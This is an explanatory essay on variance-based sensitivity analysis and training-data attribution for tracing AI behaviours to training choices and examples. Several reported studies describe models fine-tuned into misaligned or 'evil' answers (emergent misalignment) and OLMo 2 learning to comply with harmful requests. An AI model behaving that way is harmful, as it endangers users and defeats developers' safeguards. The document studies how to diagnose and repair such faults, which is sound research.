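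A *Gaussian process* assumes that similar recipes give similar scores. It predicts the score of an untried recipe from the scores of the recipes already run, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Each prediction has a margin of error, which is wider for recipes less like those already run.

Climate scientists have used this method at full scale. In *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing* (2013), Carslaw, Lee and colleagues studied how airborne particles have altered clouds, and through them the planet's energy balance, since about 1750. They varied 28 uncertain inputs of a global aerosol model and fitted Gaussian process emulators to 168 runs. Direct sampling with N = 500 would have needed 15,000 runs. Natural emissions, such as volcanic sulphur dioxide and sea spray, accounted for 45% of the variance in the estimated effect, and human emissions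 for 34%. Better measurements of today's polluted air would therefore not necessarily make the estimate more certain.

Sensitivity analysis is harder for training runs than for most simulators because the outcome varies with the random seed. Panin finds that estimates from emulators can converge fast if the outcome has no random noise, varies smoothly and depends on few inputs. For a smooth function of two factors (smoothness 4 in Panin's notation), doubling the number of runs can cut the squared error of the indices about sixteenfold without noise, ignoring a logarithmic term. With noise, the squared error falls by a factor of only about 1.7. Panin counts a model as noiseless if the analyst controls its random generator, so one could use the same training seed for every run. The indices would then describe that one seed and might not hold for another.

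### How emulator error enters the indices

The indices computed from an emulator are exact for the emulator but only approximate for the real outcome. Panin proved a bound on the difference. Let ℰ be the emulator's root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true outcome. Then no first-order, interaction or total-effect index can be wrong by more than ℰ. If the true index is zero, the estimate can't exceed ℰ².

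ℰ² is the share of the variance that the emulator does not explain, so the bound is easy to write in terms of R², the usual measure of fit.

| Variance the emulator explains (R²) | Largest possible error in any index (ℰ) | Largest index a factor with no effect can get (ℰ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If an emulator explains 90% of the variance, an index of 0.3 computed from it could really be 0.6. These are worst cases, and typical errors are smaller. But Panin also shows that some functions reach the bound, so nobody can tighten it without assuming more about the outcome. The last column is more encouraging, because with the same emulator, a factor whose estimated total effect is above 0.10 must have some real effect.

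To estimate ℰ, the analyst holds out some runs, predicts their scores with the emulator and measures the error. If scores vary between seeds, the measured error includes this variation, which no emulator could predict, and so overstates the emulator's own error. To separate seed variation from emulator error, the analyst needs repeated runs of the same recipe with different seeds.

Emulators also help with the objection that the indices depend on the chosen ranges. Panin's bound holds even if the runs used to fit the emulator come from a different distribution than the one the indices refer to. An analyst can therefore fit one emulator over a wide range and then compute one set of indices for a cautious developer and another for an auditor who expects bad data. But the analyst has to measure ℰ separately for each set, on test recipes drawn from that set's distribution.

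### Mixing cheap runs with costly ones

*Multi-fidelity* estimation combines many runs of a small or briefly trained proxy model with a few runs of the expensive model. To estimate the expensive model's average score, for example, the analyst trains both models on some recipes and only the proxy on many more. The estimate is

average of the expensive runs + α × (average of all proxy runs − average of the proxy runs that have an expensive partner)

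The term in brackets measures how unrepresentative the shared recipes happen to be, and α scales this correction to the expensive model. Sensitivity indices require averages of squares and products of scores, which the analyst can correct in the same way.

The gain depends on how well the two models' scores correlate across recipes. Suppose a proxy run takes a hundredth of the compute of an expensive run, and the budget covers 100 expensive runs. The same budget would cover 80 expensive runs and 2,000 proxy runs. If the correlation is 0.9, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 360 expensive runs. If it is 0.5, the equivalent is about 105, which hardly justifies the extra work. If α is fixed in advance, even a poor proxy doesn't bias the estimate, because the correction averages to zero. This makes the method safer than studying the proxy alone and assuming the results transfer.

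### fANOVA and its random forest

Machine learning researchers have used variance-based analysis for over a decade, mostly on *hyperparameters*, the settings of a learning algorithm such as the learning rate. The tool they know best is fANOVA (functional analysis of variance), which Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown presented in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (2014). They built it to reuse existing results from automatic tuning programs, which try hundreds of settings in search of the best one. fANOVA fits an emulator to the logs of these programs.

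The emulator is a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the space of settings into boxes and predicts one constant score in each box, which makes averages easy to compute. A tree's average prediction at a given learning rate is the mean score of the boxes that contain that rate, weighted by the share of the space of other settings that each box covers. Hutter and colleagues proved that this gives exact averages for the tree, in time proportional to the number of boxes. Their algorithm computes the variance shares of single factors and pairs for each tree, then computes the mean and spread of those shares across the trees.

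In the two-factor example, suppose a tree splits on the data first and then splits only the bad data by learning rate. It has three boxes, with predictions of 12 for harmless data, 22 for bad data with a low learning rate, and 34 for bad data with a high one. The average prediction is 23 at a high learning rate (half of 12 plus half of 34) and 17 at a low one (half of 12 plus half of 22).

| | True share | Share according to the tree |
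|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Learning rate alone | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Interaction | 0.19 | 0.11 |

This tree explains 97.6% of the variance in the true scores, but it doubles the learning rate's share and nearly halves the interaction's because it lacks one split. Panin's bound on the error is 0.15 here, and the largest error is 0.08.

Hutter and colleagues tested fANOVA on a topic-modelling algorithm for which they had the results of all 288 combinations of three hyperparameters. The forest, fitted to a random 100 of these results, predicted averages close to the true ones. Batch size alone explained 65% of the variance in model quality, and its interaction with a "forgetting" rate explained another 18%. The forgetting rate explained the most variance in running time, at 54%, followed by batch size at 21%.

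They then applied it to Auto-WEKA, a system with 768 hyperparameters. On five datasets, the type of learning algorithm explained between 31% and 58% of the variance, and no other hyperparameter explained nearly as much. On solvers for hard combinatorial problems, the individual effects of hyperparameters together explained between 20% and 88%. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a few hyperparameters often cause most of the variation. This partly supports the "sparsity of factors", the simulator modellers' rule of thumb that few inputs matter, but the rule has exceptions. For one solver, individual and pairwise effects together explained only 31% of the variance, so more than two thirds came from combinations of three or more hyperparameters.

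van Rijn and Hutter (2017), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, applied the method to three kinds of classifier on 100 datasets, using 250,195 runs that took 3,184 days of processor time. They required at least 150 runs per dataset to make the forest reliable, for classifiers with up to six hyperparameters. That is a useful benchmark for a study of fine-tuning choices, where 150 runs are affordable, though their classifiers took about 18 minutes of processor time per run.

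Reusing logs could help safety research too. Developers already train many small models to tune their recipes. If they kept those models, they could score each one for sycophancy or refusals and run fANOVA on the scores without training any new models. The main drawback is that tuning programs concentrate on recipes that look good, so the forest would have little data from the regions where the worst behaviour may lie.

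### HyperSHAP and the worst case

A setting's share of the variance doesn't always show how much can be gained by changing it. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, AAAI 2026) illustrates this with two hyperparameters, one with two possible values and the other with m + 1. Each adds one point to performance at its best value and nothing otherwise. They are equally useful, but the variance from the first is 1/4 and the variance from the second is m/(m + 1)², which is 0.09 for m = 9. The second looks less important because most of its values are equally bad.

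HyperSHAP therefore offers a different measure, *tunability*. For every subset of the hyperparameters, it finds the best performance achievable by tuning that subset while the others stay at their defaults. It then divides the total improvement among the hyperparameters using the Shapley value, the same rule Owen and Prieur used to divide the variance.

On a benchmark based on a transformer language model, Wever and colleagues compared a tunability analysis with an ablation, which explained the difference between a default and one tuned configuration. The ablation attributed most of the gain to the initial learning rate. The tunability analysis assigned equal importance to the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum, with a negative interaction, because tuning either would have achieved much the same gain. The ablation correctly described what the tuning program had done, but didn't show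 that tuning momentum was an alternative.

Wever and colleagues mention that replacing the best reachable performance with the worst shows which settings one must not get wrong. This version seems to me more useful for safety. In the two-factor example, suppose the default is harmless data and a low learning rate, which gives a misaligned-answer rate of 14%. Changing only the data can raise it to 22%, changing only the learning rate can't raise it, and changing both can raise it to 34%. The data therefore adds 8 points if it changes first and 20 if it changes second, while the learning rate adds 0 or 12. Averaging over the two orders attributes 14 of the 20 points of possible harm to the data and 6 to the learning rate. A developer can act on these numbers more easily than on shares of variance, because they are in percentage points and refer to the developer's own recipe.

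These explanations require a lot of computation, because ten factors have 1,024 subsets and each subset requires a search for the best or worst recipe. Wever and colleagues run the searches on an emulator instead, and prove that if its error is at most ε, the error in the explanations is at most 2ε. Their tunability analyses took 6 to 15 minutes for up to seven hyperparameters, and up to 8.5 hours for ten. On the two datasets they show, tuning the two hyperparameters that tunability ranked highest worked better than tuning the two that fANOVA ranked highest. This is unsurprising, because tunability measures the improvement from tuning, which is also what the test compared.

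### Data against hyperparameters in 175 runs

The analyses described so far mostly concern small or old-fashioned models. *Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova and colleagues, 2026) applies analysis of variance to language model pretraining. The study took about 1,000 pretraining runs and used Arabic as an example of a language with little training text.

Jeha and colleagues ran every combination of settings in a grid, so they did not need an emulator. They trained a model with 150 million weights on seven amounts of Arabic text, from 25 million to 2 billion tokens. They combined each amount with five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small to prevent overfitting. This gave 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 runs, each with 100 passes through its data. The outcome was the *validation loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts Arabic text it has not seen.

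| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Amount of data alone | 58.1% |
| Amount of data combined with learning rate | 37.5% |
| Learning rate alone | 4.4% |
| Everything else, including all effects of weight decay | Less than 0.1% for each term |

Jeha and colleagues add the first two rows together and attribute 96% of the variance to data. This is correct as a total effect, but the interaction also counts towards the total effect of the learning rate, which is 4.4 + 37.5 = 41.9%. As in the invented example, a factor with a tiny first-order index matters a lot. This happens because the lowest learning rate leaves the model badly undertrained when there is a lot of data, but does less harm when there is little.

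The result also depends on the range of hyperparameters included. When Jeha and colleagues kept only the 15 best of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the share due to data alone rose to 80%. With the best eight to ten, it was 94–96%. For someone who already knows roughly which learning rates work, the amount of data is nearly all that matters.

A second set of grids, run on three larger models, varied how often the Arabic text was repeated in a mixture with English, again together with learning rate and weight decay.

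| Model size (weights) | Single factors | Pairs of factors | All three together, plus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 600 million | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 1.43 billion | 12% | 50% | 39% |

In the largest model, single factors explain almost nothing, so anyone who tuned one setting at a time could miss the best combination. Much of the 39% in the last column comes from five combinations of learning rate and weight decay that worked very badly. Without them, it falls to about 4%, but the interactions between pairs remain large. Jeha and colleagues made only one run per recipe, so they can't separate a three-way interaction from differences between seeds. This hardly matters at 150 million weights, where the two together account for less than 0.1%. But a misaligned-answer rate computed from a few hundred sampled answers is likely to be much noisier than a loss averaged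 over a large body of text.

They saved many runs by keeping the learning rate constant during training, which let them read the loss after 1, 5 or 50 passes from a single run. Under the more usual schedule, the learning rate falls towards a planned end, so each length of training would need its own run. Researchers who study how behaviour changes with the length of fine-tuning could do the same, though their models would be somewhat worse.

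However, complete grids don't scale to many factors. Ten factors with five settings each would need almost 10 million runs. An analysis of loss also can't replace an analysis of behaviour. In the 1.43-billion-weight model, adding English improved validation loss as much as having 3.2 times as much Arabic text would, but it improved accuracy on science questions in Arabic as much as having 8.1 times as much would. If two measures of competence disagree that much about one training choice, there is little reason to expect either to give the right shares for deception or refusals.

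### Rare failures

A safety researcher may object that variance is the wrong thing to explain. Suppose that the misaligned-answer rate varies across recipes with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that one recipe in a thousand raises the rate by another 20 points. The ordinary variation has a variance of 25, and the rare jump adds only 0.4, or less than 2% of the total. An analyst who drops factors with small indices could therefore drop the ones that cause the jump, which may be the failure that matters most.

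*Goal-oriented* sensitivity analysis changes the outcome to whether a recipe falls into a region the analyst chooses, such as the worst 10% of recipes. The analyst then asks which factors determine this. *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* does this with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures the strength of any dependence between two quantities, not just dependence through averages.

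The calculation compares two distributions for each factor: its values among all recipes and its values among the recipes in the region. If they are the same, the factor on its own tells us nothing about who ends up there. If z = 1 marks the recipes in the region, then

HSIC(Xᵢ, z) = P(z = 1)² × (distance between the two distributions)²

The distance depends on a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two values are. For a factor with two settings, the simplest kernel is 1 if the values are equal and 0 otherwise. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities. In the example, a recipe fails, with a rate above 30%, only if it combines bad data with a high learning rate. Half of all recipes use the bad data, but all the failures do, so the squared distance for data is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The learning rate has the same squared distance,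 so HSIC ranks the two factors equally, as the Sobol' indices for this limit did.

HSIC also needs fewer runs. It takes N in total, where the standard Sobol' scheme takes N(k + 2) for k hyperparameters, and it can use the results of an ordinary random search. The paper demonstrated the method on 10,000 tiny networks trained to approximate a curve, with 14 hyperparameters varying at random. Sobol' indices at the same N would have taken 160,000 runs. The choice of optimiser mattered by far the most for whether a network was in the best 10%, followed by the activation function, the loss function and the number of layers. The other hyperparameters' scores were smaller than the estimation error.

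HSIC can miss interactions when it is computed for one factor at a time. Two factors can each have an HSIC of zero even though their combination determines the outcome, for instance if a failure requires exactly one of two changes. To detect this, the analyst has to compute HSIC for pairs of factors, which takes no extra runs. Any pair that contains a strong factor scores highly, so the analyst should compare only pairs of weak factors. In the demonstration, this showed that the number of units per layer, which ranked 13th of 14 on its own, mattered in combination with batch size.

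The paper's method also handles factors that exist only in some recipes. LoRA rank, for example, has no meaning in a run that adjusts all the weights. Filling in a dummy value would make such a factor look less important than it is, so the method analyses it only among the runs that use it and compares it with the other factors in those runs.

I think this answers half of the objection. HSIC stops common, harmless variation from hiding the failures, but it can only analyse failures that occur in the runs. If one recipe in a thousand fails, 10,000 runs contain about ten failures, and a Morris screening of 110 runs has a 90% chance of containing none. An emulator doesn't help much, because it assumes that nothing abrupt happens between runs. With a few hundred runs, researchers can realistically study "the worst 10%", but not a one-in-a-thousand recipe unless they already have an idea where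 to look.

### How close existing studies come to safety

Sobol' indices can be applied to the training of large neural networks, as Romero, Gómez-Canaval and Torre (2024) did in *Automatic Speech Recognition Advancements for Indigenous Languages of the Americas*. They fine-tuned speech-recognition models with 300 million and 1 billion weights for five languages, including Quechua and Guarani. They varied six choices, including the learning rate (over a thousandfold range), the number of updates, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and how long part of the network stayed frozen at the start. The analysis pointed to the freezing period and dropout as crucial.

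This study has nearly the design that a safety study would need, with a pretrained model, a handful of fine-tuning choices, and first-order and total-effect indices, but its outcome is the rate of transcription errors. The other machine-learning studies in this section explain loss, accuracy or running time rather than a safety behaviour. They show that the method works on training runs and that interactions can be large, but they don't show whether data or learning rate matters more for sycophancy.

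A first study of that question could be small. Screening ten fine-tuning choices would take 110 runs. If four remained after screening, a polynomial emulator up to degree three would have 35 weights, and 100 runs to fit it plus 30 to test it would be a reasonable start. The total would be 240 runs, or $480 if each run took one GPU-hour at $2. A judge model would also have to score 400 sampled answers from each trained model, or 96,000 in total, which may well cost more than the training. Using three seeds per recipe would triple the number of runs, the number of answers and the cost.

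## The case for tracing behaviour to training examples

A study of that kind might find that the choice of fine-tuning data explains most of the variance in sycophancy. The developer would then know to look at the data, but might still have hundreds of thousands of examples to search. Sensitivity analysis usually treats a dataset as a single factor with a few settings. Training-data attribution instead scores each example by how much it contributed to the behaviour.

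Much of a model's behaviour comes from its data, and sometimes from a tiny part of it. Tülu 3, an open assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), sometimes answers ordinary questions with code if the question uses formal words. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the fine-tuning data, where the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. Only 220 of its 940,000 fine-tuning examples concern its identity, but they were enough to teach it this mistake. A study of learning rates and batch sizes would be unlikely to reveal either cause.

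A developer can also act on the answer directly, by deleting the examples, correcting them or adding examples of the opposite behaviour. Most attribution methods work on a model that already exists, which is a big advantage for anyone who can afford to train only once.

### Influence functions

Influence functions start from a thought experiment. Suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over N examples, where the loss L measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε and train again. The new weights θ(ε) minimise

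(1/N) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each weight, this means

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Finally, let f be the behaviour of interest. By the chain rule, the effect of the extra weight on f is

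I(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence function. The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and only a little where it curves sharply, because moving further would greatly raise the loss on the other examples. The first factor measures how much the movement changes the behaviour. A positive score means that more weight on the example would strengthen the behaviour. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted effect of removal is −I(z)/N.

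We can test the prediction on a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose training minimises the average loss ½(z − θ)² over 100 numbers, fifty of them +10 and fifty −10. This sets θ to their average, so θ̂ is 0, and the Hessian is 1. If f is θ itself, the influence of each number is the number itself. The formula predicts that removing one +10 will change the average by −0.1, and the true change is −0.101. If we remove all fifty, the predicted changes add up to −5, but the average drops to −10. The formula describes the effect of a very small change in the weighting of the training examples, and it can be badly wrong about large changes, even for a model this simple.

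For a language model, the obstacle is the Hessian. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Even a rank-16 LoRA addition to one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 131,000 weights, and so a Hessian with 17 billion entries. Researchers need only the product of the inverse Hessian with a gradient, not the whole inverse, but Grosse, Bae and colleagues identify computing this product as the main reason influence functions are hard to scale, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

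Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores the curvature between layers. It reconstructs each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, then applies a correction. For a full 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact part has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 16.8 million each. They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. It was about as accurate as older estimators and computed the product orders of magnitude faster. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that EK-FAC offered the best trade-off between accuracy and computation in its tests. One rival gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation per pair of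 examples.

Two further compromises matter for safety. The derivation assumes that training stopped at a minimum, which is rarely true for a large network. It also needs a behaviour f that changes smoothly with the weights, and the rate of misaligned answers, as scored by a judge model, does not change smoothly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common substitute, the average log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed set of answers that show the behaviour. The scores then describe effects on that probability rather than on what the model writes freely.

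### Datamodels and their link to variance shares

Instead of predicting the effect of removing data, one can simply remove data many times and watch. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with image classifiers, because each took only 17 seconds to train on one GPU. They trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 images in a standard dataset called CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded how much higher the model scored the right label than the best wrong one. They then fitted a regression that predicts this margin from which training images the model saw:

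Y ≈ θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the training set included image i and 0 otherwise, and the weight θᵢ estimates how including that image changes the margin. (The θs are not the network's weights.) The formula's predictions for new random halves correlated with the real average outcomes at more than 0.99, which is surprising for such a simple formula, given how complicated deep network training is. Ilyas and colleagues also used the θs to choose which training images to remove. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images was enough to make the models misclassify the test image.

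The drawback is that this requires training many models. At $2 per GPU-hour, 300,000 LoRA runs of one hour each would cost $600,000. But a safety researcher can include or leave out whole groups of examples, such as all the data from one source, rather than individual examples. With twenty groups, there are only 21 coefficients to estimate, and about a hundred runs could be enough.

A datamodel for groups is a sensitivity analysis whose factors are the presence or absence of each group. Suppose that each run includes each group with probability p, independently of the others. Then every xᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and the term θᵢxᵢ has variance θᵢ²p(1 − p). If the outcome is exactly linear, these variances add up to the total. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, and the first-order index of a group, its share of the variance on its own, is

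Sᵢ = θᵢ² / (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

If three groups raise the misaligned-answer rate by 6, 3 and 2 percentage points, the squared effects are 36, 9 and 4. These add up to 49, so the indices are 36/49, 9/49 and 4/49. Because the effects are squared, the first group's index is four times the second's, although its effect is only twice as large.

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) analyse the case where behaviour is not linear. They average the outcome over repeated training runs to remove the effect of the seed. They prove that the best linear weights still measure the average effect of including each example, and that the variance left unexplained by the regression comes entirely from interactions. In this case, the true first-order index has the total variance in its denominator. The last column of the table assumes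 p = ½ and a total variance of 20.

| Group | Weight | Share if the outcome is linear | Index if the total variance is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 36/49 = 0.73 | 0.45 |
| B | 3 | 9/49 = 0.18 | 0.11 |
| C | 2 | 4/49 = 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Interactions | – | 0 | 0.39 |

The equivalence depends on each group being included independently and with the same probability. If 98% of the runs included group A, and half included each of the others, A's share in the linear case would drop from 0.73 to 0.18, even though its effect on the model would not change. Ilyas and colleagues always include exactly half the examples, so including one makes the others slightly less likely to be included. The resulting correlation is negligible with 50,000 images, but with four groups, of which each run includes two, it is −1/3, and the simple formula no longer works.

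Like all variance shares, these don't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so a developer who wants to fix a model would do better to look at the weights.

### Safety uses

Ordinary influence functions explain the probability of particular answers, so they tend to flag training examples that merely resemble those answers. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, changes what f measures to try to avoid this. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text, and researchers can often find a direction in them that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The study sets f to how far the activations lie along that direction and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

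In one example, a model's answer recommended buying a weapon for revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy in passing. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the new method traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the method, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained, and had a judge model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the top examples reduced the score substantially on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions throughout.

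The most striking result came from the reverse test on the insecure-code dataset, where training on only the most influential examples gave an evil score of about 10%, compared with about 1% for training on all the data. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because half of the full dataset was harmless and any method that could tell good code from bad would have selected a higher proportion of bad code. A comparison with a random sample of the bad half would show how much the ranking adds.

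Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts by replacing the Hessian, and then other terms, with simpler ones. The *vector filter* measures how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction. *Projection difference* first subtracts the activations of the answer the model would have given anyway, because training on a response the model already gives teaches it little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,170 seconds with the full method, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the wrong answers contain nothing overtly evil.

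On a real dataset of conversations with volunteers, the vector filter worked best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. The filter's effect on safety was small in absolute terms because the full dataset did little harm.

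*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, learned during preference tuning to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this fault, and the model had refused such requests before that stage. For 150 of them, Goodfire subtracted the activations of the earlier refusal from those of the later harmful answer, and averaged the differences into one direction. It then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. In the top five pairs, the preferred answer complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused.

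Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the preference tuning:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing pairs chosen by a gradient-based method or a judge model reduced the behaviour less at this size, although both did better when Goodfire removed only a few pairs. Scoring the data cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the alternatives. This is the best evidence so far that attribution can repair a real safety fault, because the work started with a natural failure and ended with a retrained model. However, the most effective change needed no scores for individual examples once Goodfire knew which four models to drop. A datamodel with 20 groups,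 one for each source, might have found them too, but it would have needed many more training runs.

Murray and colleagues' tool, TURF, traces failures to training data without using gradients or activations. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. For a given failure, TURF finds the 1,000 response descriptions most similar to the bad behaviour and counts how often each feature appears in the corresponding prompts. For the unwanted code, formal vocabulary appeared in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 descriptions.

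Such a count is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested one case by retraining. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he didn't. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in questions of this form, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples and of examples that accept true claims. Removing examples that reject false claims or adding ones that accept true claims reduced the error, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of the dataset that the 250 examples came from also made the model less inclined to contradict people in general. A score for each example on its own would not show how these two sources of contradiction combine.

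### Checking the scores against retraining

In these successful cases, the researchers checked their attributions by retraining the model. Most users of attribution don't, because the method is meant to avoid retraining. Their conclusions are therefore only as reliable as the attribution scores, which several studies from 2026 suggest are often poor.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined a newer family of methods that don't assume training reached a minimum. These follow the actual sequence of updates instead. If the model saw example z at step s, then leaving it out of that step changes the final loss on a test example by about

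ηₛ ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ × [product over later steps t of (I − ηₜHₜ)] × ∇ℓ(z)

where η is the learning rate, ℓ the loss and I the identity matrix. The term on the right is the example's pull at step s, and the product carries its effect through all the later updates. The formula assumes a simple optimiser, SGD, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. But developers almost always use AdamW, which also takes past gradients into account and scales the step for each weight separately.

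Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the scores from both formulas with the results of retraining. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the scores put the examples in exactly the right order and 0 means their order is unrelated to the right one.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
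| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting the optimiser helps a great deal, but on the larger model the ranking is good only at a very low learning rate. Each step adds an error that grows with the size of the update, and the errors accumulate over the rest of training, so scores are least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long run. Even the retraining used here is a narrow test, since it removes one example from one update.

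Different methods also disagree about which examples matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model or shared words. Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. Kowal and colleagues found correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 between ordinary influence functions and their own method on three of their four datasets.

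Methods with low agreement can't all give good estimates of what retraining would do, but the disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong. Two methods can also rank a whole dataset differently but agree on its worst few examples. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone who wants to blame or clear a particular dataset could choose the method that gives the desired answer.

The most direct test of influence scores is to use them to choose which training examples to change, then retrain. Luo and colleagues did this with four open models, selecting 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by influence. They tried to change how often the models abstained, meaning admitted that a question has no known answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They cite two earlier studies, from 2025 and July 2026, that likewise found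 little advantage over changing random examples. Luo and colleagues then kept the same prompts but rewrote the answers. Abstention increased when the new answers admitted not knowing and decreased when they didn't, and both effects were much larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

The pattern was similar for refusals in OLMo2-7B. In this table, "helpful" examples are those whose influence scores predict that they make the model refuse harmful requests more often, and "harmful" examples are those predicted to make it refuse them less often. Higher numbers mean safer behaviour.

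| Change | WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Delete "harmful" examples | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Delete random examples | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples as refusals | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples as compliance | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Rewrite random examples as compliance | 0.35 | 0.63 |

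Deleting the examples that supposedly made the model less safe did not make it safer. Rewriting examples worked, but on WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to teach compliance did nearly as much damage as rewriting those chosen by influence. Rewriting examples as refusals also worsened the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.52 to 0.25.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples that can substantially change a model's behaviour, though reweighting those examples fails to reveal this. That is useful for someone who wants to change a model, but it doesn't show that the scores identify the causes of its behaviour. The influence formula predicts the effect of reweighting, and that prediction failed. Rewriting an answer trains the model on something new, so the effect of the rewrite doesn't show what the model learned from the old answer.

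Deletion can also fail even when the scores are right. If a thousand examples teach the same habit, removing the worst fifty changes little, because the rest still teach it. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly reports that no small set of examples was critical to the concepts that networks represent internally. Fine-tuning may also trigger behaviour the model had learned during pretraining, in which case almost any fine-tuning data would trigger it. Deletion would therefore work best when the behaviour comes from a distinct set of examples that contradict the rest, as it did for Goodfire.

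The size of the pieces of training data also matters. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on toxic language in a small model, Pythia-160M. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Targeting about 2% of individual tokens instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Many of the flagged documents were harmless apart from a few words.

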